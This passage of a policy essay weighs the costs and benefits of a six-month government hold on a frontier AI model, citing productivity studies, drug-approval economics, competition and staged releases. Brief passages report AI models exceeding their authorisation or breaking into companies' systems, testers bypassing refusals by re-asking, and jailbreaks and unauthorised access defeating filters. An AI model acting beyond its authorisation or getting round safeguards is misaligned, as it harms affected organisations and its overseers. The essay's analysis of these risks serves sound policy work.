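Studies of productivity might fill that gap, but few of them separate one generation of models from the next. The closest thing to an experiment on taking a model away happened in Italy, where the privacy regulator banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. Experienced programmers in Italy became less productive on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

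*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that programmers who belonged to an organisation were 50% less likely to publish a software release in the first two business days of the ban, but soon recovered. Whichever version is right, the ban did little lasting damage, although ChatGPT was much less useful for programming in 2023 than models are now. The ban also took away a tool that people had built into their work, as did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, whereas delaying the release of Alder's model would interrupt nobody.

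Official statistics cannot settle how much a six-month delay would cost, because gross domestic product counts goods and services at the prices people pay. A free chatbot that gives better answers adds nothing to it directly. Companies also need time to change how they work. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) describes a "J-curve", in which measured productivity first dips while companies retrain staff and redesign processes, then rises as that investment brings returns. A new model's benefits in its first six months may therefore be small. Companies can begin learning and reorganising with the models they have, which weakens the objection that a hold would push back the whole curve, including its most valuable part. That loss would be serious if they had to wait for Alder's model to begin.

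The same review discusses a cautious forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculates that AI will raise American productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, each year of progress would add at most about $20 billion to annual output. If all AI progress stopped for six months and then caught up at once, the shortfall would grow from nothing to a rate of $10 billion a year. It would average $5 billion a year over those six months, for a total loss of about $2.5 billion, or $0.4 billion a month. Many economists expect far larger gains from AI, so this is a low estimate.

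### Chatbots that reached Europe late

Regulators have delayed AI products before, mostly over privacy. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, and by June it was available in 180 countries but not in the EU, according to Brinkmann (2023), *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again*. Google had planned to launch it there in June. Engadget's *Google forced to delay Bard AI's EU launch over privacy concerns* reports that the Irish Data Protection Commission, Google's main privacy regulator in the EU, had not received a detailed briefing or an assessment of the effect on users' data. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about a month late. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) explains that, in return, Europeans got clearer information about how Google used their data and more control over it.

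Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after Meta unveiled it in the United States, according to The News International's *Meta to bring generative AI assistant to EU this week*. Meta had planned to train its models on what European adults shared on Facebook and Instagram, but halted this after meetings with the Irish regulator. It called the halt a "step backwards for European innovation", in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *Meta AI coming to Europe months on from DPC request*. The European version handled only text at first, and Meta had not trained it on European data (ITdaily's *Meta AI finally comes to Europe, but with limited functions*).

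It is not always clear whether a rule caused a delay. When OpenAI kept a new ChatGPT feature out of the EU in 2024, the press attributed the delay to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) pointed out that this ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions. OpenAI announced in October that it would release the feature across the EU.

There is no good estimate of how much Europeans lost because of these delays. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) reports that the assistant had more than 700 million monthly users by then, but the number of users elsewhere does not show how much Europeans missed. They could use ChatGPT for nearly all of the time they waited. In a small American survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran in December 2024, the median user valued all AI tools together at 52 cents a month. If typical Europeans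 valued them similarly, they lost almost nothing by going without one of several free chatbots, though heavy users may have lost more.

Unlike Bard and Meta AI, Alder's model would have no similar product on sale, so the European delays suggest the least that people would lose by waiting for it. Europe also had an advantage that Alder's regulator would lack, because people in other countries were using Bard and Meta AI and finding their faults while Europeans waited.

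### A billion dollars a month

An illustrative figure for the cost to the public in Alder's case is $1 billion a month, or $6 billion over six months. It covers the value that customers and everyone who depends on them would miss, minus what the customers would have paid, and excludes Alder's own losses.

The figure works out to a loss of almost $9 a month for each of the 115 million American users. That is about 7% of the average value they place on all AI tools, but about three quarters of the median. Ordinary consumers would probably lose less than that by waiting for Alder's model, so the estimate is reasonable only if a large part of the benefit goes to businesses, researchers and other heavy users.

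The cost would be higher if the model could do valuable work that current models cannot, or if many companies were ready to adopt it at once. Including customers in other countries would also raise the cost, since they would lose access too, though an American regulator might ignore them. The cost would be lower if rivals released similar models during the delay, if the heaviest users got early access, or if companies needed most of the six months to fit the model into their work.

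The figure should also include large but unlikely benefits, just as an estimate of the risk should include unlikely disasters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Alder's model leads to a medical advance worth $100 billion a year, and the hold delays that advance by six months. The expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, which adds about $80 million to the cost of each month. A regulator who thought the chance was 10% would add over $800 million a month, nearly doubling the total. People who expect AI to transform medicine soon will therefore consider $1 billion a month much too low, and the surveys of current users cannot prove them wrong.

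### What drug approval shows

Economists have studied the harm from safety delays most closely in medicine. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on new drugs after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. Until then, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had up to 180 days to block a new drug as unsafe, almost exactly as long as the proposed hold on Alder. The new law removed the time limit and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

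Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the 1962 drug law was responsible, he used data from before the law to model drug introductions based on the size of the market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period. He also found that American companies introduced slightly more new drugs than British ones in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many in the late 1960s.

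He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never reached the market. Even on pessimistic assumptions about how doctors prescribed, the law saved patients at most about $140 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs. Adding the effect of weaker competition on prices, he concluded that the law was as costly to patients as a 5% to 10% tax on all their medicines.

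The study's warning applies more to a permanent system of holds than to a single hold. Most of the loss came from drugs that companies did not develop because approval had become too expensive, and one six-month hold would hardly have such an effect on AI. If developers expected a hold on every new model, some would build fewer. Peltzman's model also used only 15 yearly observations, so it may have missed some other change in the 1960s. He left drug safety out of the calculation and conceded that his analysis was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which limits its relevance here because Alder's regulator fears an unusually harmful model.

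Later work did count the harm from unsafe drugs. From 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts charged drug companies fees and in return required the FDA to aim for set review deadlines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used data on sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that faster reviews were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They compared this with an extreme upper limit of 56,000 years of life lost to unsafe drugs, which assumes that faster reviews caused every later withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

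Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm. The benefit is less certain than it seems, because the researchers inferred the years of life from money and did not observe anyone living longer. But the result is hard to dismiss, and it supports those who think that safety agencies undervalue time. It does not support skipping tests, because companies still had to run their trials and the agency just spent less time deciding what the results meant. A regulator could do the same for Alder by paying for more testers and setting a deadline for its own decision.

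Other researchers have asked how much proof a regulator should demand. An American drug trial normally allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold that would do patients the least expected harm, given how deadly each disease is. The best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no good treatment, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) explains that a dying patient loses little by trying a drug that fails and a great deal by missing one that works. It also argues that a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000.

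Both ideas partly apply to AI. A regulator could accept weaker evidence when a few hospitals want Alder's model for a problem no current model can solve, and require stronger evidence before Alder offers it to everyone.

The comparison with drugs fails here because a mistaken release of an AI model is more likely to harm people who don't use it. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the people who take it, and they or their doctors can weigh the risk against the disease. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. But if a criminal uses Alder's model to attack a hospital, the patients have had no say in the risk and may have gained nothing from the model. A customer's eagerness to use the model is therefore weak evidence that releasing it is worth the danger.

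The drug studies estimate the losses from delay, but their estimates of harm come from ordinary side effects and cannot be used to put an upper limit on the harm a dangerous model might do.

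## How competition changes the decision

Opponents of a hold on a single developer argue that Alder would lose customers while it waited, first to the American companies a few months behind it, and later to foreign developers and open-weight models. The public would then get a similar model anyway, perhaps from a company that had tested it less.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made this argument at the national level in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. In News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026), he complains about blocked data centres, state regulations and the push for pre-approval of frontier models, and concludes, "This is how you lose the AI race." K3 had just topped a public ranking for one kind of web programming, but Moonshot itself placed it behind the best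 models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall.

Lost customers may be hard to win back. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how low prices and downloadable weights have spread Chinese models around the world, and how wide use helps their developers improve them. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Still, a customer who mainly wants a cheap model to run on its own machines would probably not have bought Alder's. Alder is more likely to lose customers who want the most capable model, and most of them would go to another American company.

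### How far behind the rivals are

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that at least one would catch up with Alder during a six-month hold. Several measurements cover Chinese and open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long these models take to reach the leaders' level. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers a strong Chinese model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares only hacking ability. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

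| Comparison | Gap | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months on average | Since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | About 8 months | April 2026 | NIST |
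| Chinese models behind American ones | About 6.5 months | October 2026 | ServerNews |

Researchers disagree about the trend. The gap AISI found in hacking ability had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the open models were catching up in that area. CAISI thought the overall gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed it holding steady and that CAISI, as a government body, may have a political agenda. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to reach as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

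Stanford University's AI Index gave a much smaller figure for the American lead, 2.7% in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). The figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. But Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of the score means little. A lead of 39 points means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. These preferences also reveal little about whether a model can break into a network. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

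Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China.

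Part of the explanation is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the Institute for Progress's calculation that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that developers with less computing power can copy the leaders' innovations or try to invent better methods.

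Outsiders cannot distil Alder's model until they can use it. The table measures gaps between public releases, so it does not predict how soon a rival would match an unreleased model. Delaying the release would probably slow imitators too, though they could still learn from other American models. Similarly, *America First* argues that slowing the leading American companies would probably also slow open models elsewhere.

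### Displacement of harms and benefits

When a company delays a model, rivals' models may still produce some of the same harms and benefits, an effect called displacement. People who cite competition as an argument against delay usually consider only the harms. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, delaying Alder's will not stop them. But customers can also get much of the same benefit from that rival, so the public loses less from the delay.

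| | Rivals offer the same benefits | Rivals do not offer them |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' models carry the same danger | The hold prevents little harm and costs the public little | The hold prevents little harm and costs the public a lot |
| Only Alder's model carries the danger | The hold prevents the harm and costs the public little | The hold prevents the harm and costs the public a lot |

Displacement therefore counts most heavily against a hold when rivals' models are about as dangerous as Alder's but much less useful. The same abilities usually make a model both useful and dangerous, but a weaker model with poor safeguards can be as dangerous as a stronger model with good ones. AISI's testers met few obstacles when they asked open-weight models to carry out attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got around this by asking again. A long simulated attack cost an estimated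 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5. A criminal might get more from a weaker model that almost never refuses than from Alder's, which usually does. In that case, a hold would keep a better model from the public and do little to hinder the criminal.

The argument does not apply to attacks that only the most capable models can carry out. Kimi K3's score was less than half the American average, so an attacker in July 2026 could not have switched to an open model and expected the same results.

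If a fault is peculiar to Alder's model, delaying the release keeps its full safety value even when rivals release theirs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, might have caused harm by exceeding its authorisation, and a rival's release would not have caused that harm. Rivals could also have supplied many of the same benefits in the meantime, so competition strengthens the case for waiting for this kind of fault.

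If Alder's model has a fault, nobody can be sure whether rivals' models share it. Companies train their models in similar ways, and models from several companies broke through safeguards in 2026, so a fault that seems unique to one developer may be common. If extra testing finds a fault, the regulator should have the testers run the same test on rivals' models already on the market. That would take days and would show whether delaying Alder's model prevents the harm or leaves rivals' models to cause it.

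Displacement also grows over time. At the start of the hold, no rival sells a model as capable as Alder's, so no other model replaces its harms or benefits. Once a rival catches up, each further month of delay prevents less harm and gives up less benefit. A regulator who expects a competitor in three months should judge the last three months of the proposed hold separately from the first three.

A delay can also leave cyber defenders with less time to prepare. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose an open model as good at hacking as Alder's would appear four to seven months after Alder's planned release date, whatever the regulator did. If defenders had to wait six months for Alder's model, they would have at most a month to use it before the open model appeared.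 They would have longer if the hold also delayed the open model, or if the regulator's order let them use Alder's model during the hold.

### When the competitive argument is strong

If Alder delays release and its customers move to an equally careful rival, the public loses little. If the rival is less careful, those customers end up using a more dangerous model, and the delay may increase the total harm. The argument against delaying is also strong when the rival is hostile, for example because it works closely with an unfriendly government, or when the regulator has no power over it.

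If an American competitor is about to release a model with the same untested abilities as Alder's, the regulator should apply the same test to both, though it cannot do this to a developer in Beijing.

If general release were put on hold, the country would lose sales much sooner than it lost its technical lead. Representative Don Beyer gave an example of the worry about hostile rivals in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. If Americans must keep a human in the loop of a weapon and the Chinese need not, he said, "the non-human one will beat the human one every time". But Alder's own researchers could still use its model during a hold, and the order could exempt the armed forces.

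Lost sales could eventually erode that lead, because developers pay for computing power partly out of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company with one flagship product would struggle to pay a bill that size after six months without selling the product, but a delay of a few weeks would do much less damage.

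Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that did not slow down would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody she asked in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She argues that people keep finding new reasons to fear China's progress, such as its abundant electricity, even though electricity cannot make up for missing chips. Her objection is a good one, because an official who says "not yet, because of China" should be able to say how large a lead would change that answer.

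### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used game theory to study how competition affects safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

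A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the leader will take as many precautions as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake:

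*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least *e*

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and greater enmity can increase the danger. They were surprised that better information about capabilities also increased it, because teams that know how close the race is know how much safety they must give up to win.

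The same equations apply to a rule that binds only the leader. Suppose the lead is still 0.2 and a regulator makes the leader take full precautions. The follower can now take more precautions and still win, with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. But with a lead of 0.4, the leader would choose a level of 0.8 without any rule, and the same rule would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to about 40%. If the rule binds both teams, the leader wins with full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero with either lead.

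These figures depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single winner, that each team chooses its precautions once, and that precautions always slow a team down. Real developers sell competing models side by side and release new ones every few months, and some precautions make a model more reliable and so easier to sell. Every team in the race model also understands the danger and fears it equally. But a follower that thought the danger was imaginary would take no precautions, and a rule that let it win would be disastrous. The effect of holding back only Alder therefore depends largely on how seriously the next company takes the risk.

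### How competition has shaped promises

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* gives the reasons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but they had not. Anthropic also argued that withholding its model would not make the world much safer if other companies were releasing dangerous ones. Kaplan thought that a company that stopped training frontier models while others continued would lose credibility on the risks.

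Anthropic still says it will keep to the original commitments if it has a substantial lead. This is much like the leader's strategy in the race model, which is to take as many precautions as its lead allows.

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, accepted that Anthropic's reasoning made sense on its own terms but found the change unsettling. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and Hashim thought "will not" was more accurate. He concluded that voluntary commitments do not work and hoped the episode would strengthen the case for binding rules.

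Anthropic's reasoning assumes that a rival's model would take the place of one it held back, so it is stronger for some dangers than for others. Restraint achieves little if criminals can use another company's model for the same attack. But if the danger is that Anthropic's own model might attack other companies' systems without permission, Anthropic can still prevent that harm by holding the model back, whatever its rivals release. The company therefore had less reason to drop its promise for faults of that kind.

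In November 2026, Anthropic delayed both releases and training, although no federal law required it and OpenAI was close behind. Competition had evidently not made unilateral delays impossible. But Anthropic acted only after it had taken the lead, and a pause that a company can end at any time is a much smaller commitment than an open-ended promise.

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Most of the evidence for this effect is his own account, and he has an interest in believing it.

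Fear of losing the race has also influenced governments. In May 2026, Trump postponed his executive order, citing competition with China as one reason, even though the draft only asked developers for a voluntary preview. Three weeks later, his Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's two best models, so concern about China evidently mattered less once officials feared a particular model.

### Rules for all developers

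If competition makes delaying one company's release unfair or useless, a natural remedy is to apply the same rule to every developer, so that nobody can win customers by skipping the tests. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would do this. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the law would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, require independent tests, and let the government block models it considers unsafe.

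Under a common rule, the regulator could require the same tests of every company and delay only models whose safety evidence is incomplete. Alder would lose far less ground, because a rival with a similar model would face the same scrutiny a few months later.

Critics think such rules would favour large companies. Testing has a high fixed cost, and a company like Google has income from other businesses during a delay, whereas a start-up with one model may run out of money. Exempting small companies would help, but a revenue threshold, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would exempt Alder. A threshold based on capability or computing power would fit the danger better.

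A weak rule could also protect companies without protecting the public. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI doubts that Anthropic would support a strong law, since the only federal bill it had promoted contained little of what Amodei's essay recommended. Amodei says he will make such a law a top priority, and lawmakers can test this by asking Anthropic to endorse a specific bill.

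A domestic law would not bind foreign developers. The usual proposal is to widen the American lead by restricting China's access to chips, so that American companies can wait without falling behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* attributes a seven-month lead partly to past limits. The Institute for Progress wants stricter limits, especially on Chinese companies that rent foreign data centres over the internet. It expects China's total computing power to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips.

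New export controls would probably come too late to affect a hold on Alder, because Chinese developers already have the chips they will use over the next six months. Limits on distillation could work faster, since American companies can close suspicious accounts immediately. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. For a regulator concerned about displacement, protecting models from copying may be more useful than another rule on chips.

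An agreement with China would deal with the problem more directly, if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. The White House has taken a small step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But verifying a limit on training would be hard. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, but was confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude. Inspectors could hardly confirm a pause in training if they did not know where most of the chips were. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on verification, which suggests the tools are not ready.

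An agreement about releases would be much easier to check. Anyone can see whether a company is selling a model or has published its weights, and China already has a clearance procedure. Two governments could therefore agree to hold back models that fail a shared test, and neither would need to inspect the other's data centres. They would still have to trust each other about internal deployment and military use, so the agreement would mainly reduce misuse by customers.

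### The incentive to test less

A hold can also change how companies behave before a regulator gets involved. Suppose Alder runs long tests, invites outsiders in and reports every gap it knows of, while a rival runs fewer tests and publishes a short, favorable summary. If the regulator uses Alder's disclosures to justify a hold and finds nothing comparable in the rival's summary, Alder has to wait while its less careful rival sells, and both companies will report less next time.

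Some evidence suggests that this pressure is real. Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate Anthropic's policy, wrote that one reason for the February change was that the old commitments created pressure to underplay models' abilities in internal risk assessments, with little benefit for safety. He was defending his company's decision, but the admission does not flatter Anthropic. If a voluntary promise could distort a company's own assessments, a six-month government order would probably distort them more.

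Delaying the most careful company longest also holds back the model with the lower risk. After a clean evaluation, Alder's model has a remaining risk of 1.6%. A rival's model with the same starting risk, checked by tests that catch only 30% of faulty models, would have a remaining risk of 3.6% after the same result. The rival may appear to have fewer problems only because it tested less thoroughly.

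The regulator can avoid this by fixing a list of required tests for all developers and treating a missing test as a reason for delay. A company that had already run the tests would then wait less. Outside evaluators should run some of them, so that the developer cannot decide alone what counts as passing. If a developer reports a fault itself, the delay should last only as long as repair and retesting take. A developer that hides a fault should face a penalty. American aviation regulators have similarly long waived penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

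Even with these rules, a company that discloses a serious fault will sometimes wait while a less honest rival sells its model. The regulator can reduce the rival's advantage by spot-checking models whose developers reported no problems, starting with the developers that provided the least evidence.

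## Measures short of a full delay

A six-month hold would prevent all customers from using any function of Alder's model. The regulator could instead order a shorter hold, give some customers early access, block the most dangerous functions, or allow the release and monitor it closely. It could also limit Alder's own use of the model, which restrictions on customers don't cover.

### A short renewable hold

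The regulator could order a six-week hold, renewable only if it gives a reason. In that time, Alder could reread its old test logs, run long agent tests on existing simulations and finish a paper study with novices. On the illustrative discovery curve, six weeks of testing would find about 19% of the remaining faults, compared with 60% in six months. The six-week wait would cost the public about $1.4 billion, compared with $6 billion for six months.

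A short hold reduces the same risks as a long one while it lasts. But customers can plan more easily around a fixed date than around a hold that might last six weeks or six months. The hold could also drag on, because an official who fears blame will find it safer to renew it. One sign of this is a second renewal that gives the same reason as the first and no new test result. Or the hold could end too early, before the slow tests are finished. If a laboratory study with novices finds a danger in month five, customers will already have had the model for months.

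### The staged release of Claude Mythos Preview

A staged release reduces misuse by strangers because only vetted users get the model at first. If the first users maintain important software, they can also fix flaws in it before attackers get a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026, but Anthropic has published far more about its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview that spring.

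Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything as capable as Mythos to the public.

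The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

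Repairs to open-source software were much slower. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked, and knew of repairs to only 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repaired their own code faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a model that was already public.

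On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. This gave little reason to expect a general release soon, but one week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

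Defenders had about nine weeks between the announcement and the public release, although some had started earlier. Nine weeks is less than the usual 90 days for repairing a single flaw.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He complained that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic refused to release details. He was right about the repairs, at least in open-source software. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but as a result outsiders could not check most of its claims for months. The Firefox figures suggest that Mythos was better, though they compare two different versions of the browser. Anthropic said that public models could already find many flaws, and that Mythos stood out at finding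 the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting flaws. Caution may not have been Anthropic's only motive for limiting access, since a draft announcement that leaked before the launch described the model as very expensive to run.

Keeping outsiders away also proved difficult. Freedom Bunker reports that a Discord group gained access to the model on the first day. Vetted partners faced few technical barriers. Online notes also titled *Project Glasswing*, which discuss the model's safety report, explain that automated classifiers watched for misuse by these partners but did not block it. The scheme relied on Anthropic choosing trustworthy partners and on the partners protecting their logins.

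A staged release would cost Alder less than a hold, because some of the heaviest users would get the model immediately. Everyone else would still wait, and large companies would gain an advantage over small ones. Alder would also find rare faults more slowly. If vetted users sent 100,000 requests a day, a fault that appears once in a million requests would turn up about every ten days. At the 10 million requests a day expected after general release, the same fault would turn up about ten times a day.

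A staged release would be failing if people outside the list of approved users obtained the model's output, or if the list stopped growing. Anthropic still restricts its strongest models. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals, and in November it released Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations while the public got Fable 5.2. Restricting access may be right for hacking tools, but a regulator who approves a staged release should expect some stages to become permanent.

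### Release with the riskiest functions blocked

Alder could offer the model to everyone but filter out requests for working attack code or help with dangerous pathogens. It could also withhold tools, for example by letting the model write programs but not run them on the internet. Filters mainly reduce misuse, while withholding tools also limits the damage from a model that exceeds its instructions.

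The main drawback of filters is that they block honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of Alder's 10 million daily requests are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of these but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would stop 950 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. The other 50 malicious requests would get through. Alder could loosen the filter to block fewer honest customers, but more attackers would then succeed.

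The problem is worst in cybersecurity, because a request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for access with fewer blocks, which is in effect a staged release of only the risky functions.

Filters fail when someone finds a wording they miss. The failure is obvious if the jailbreak is published, but many attackers keep theirs secret. Alder should therefore keep paying red teams to attack the filters after release, and should investigate any sudden fall in blocked requests, which may mean that attackers have found a way through.

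### Monitoring and incident reports

With monitoring, Alder accepts that some harmful requests will succeed and tries to catch the user before the next one. The public loses little besides some privacy, but the first victims get no protection. Criminals can also spread their work over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

Monitoring adds less protection to filtering if both use the same classifier. Suppose that each would catch 90% of harmful requests on its own. Only 1% would escape both if their errors were independent, but nearly 10% could escape if they share a classifier, because wording that gets past it once will probably get past it again. Alder could reduce this problem by having people review a random sample of conversations that no filter flagged.

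A duty to report incidents would let the regulator act on what Alder learns. Without one, companies can wait months to disclose an incident. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The duty needs a sensible threshold, though, because no regulator could carefully read tens of thousands of reports. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that AI companies were investigating that many incidents in which their experiments had gone wrong.

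Companies can also write reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. Thezvi worries that any developer could write risk assessments this way, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for its own use. The clearest sign that reporting is failing is that victims, journalists or researchers keep discovering incidents before the developer reports them.

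### A ready means of withdrawal

If Alder can switch the model off quickly, a fault discovered after release will do less damage, but discovering the fault quickly usually matters more. A fault that appears ten times a day will have appeared 140 times if nobody notices it for two weeks. Switching the model off within an hour of the discovery instead of a day would prevent only about ten further occurrences.

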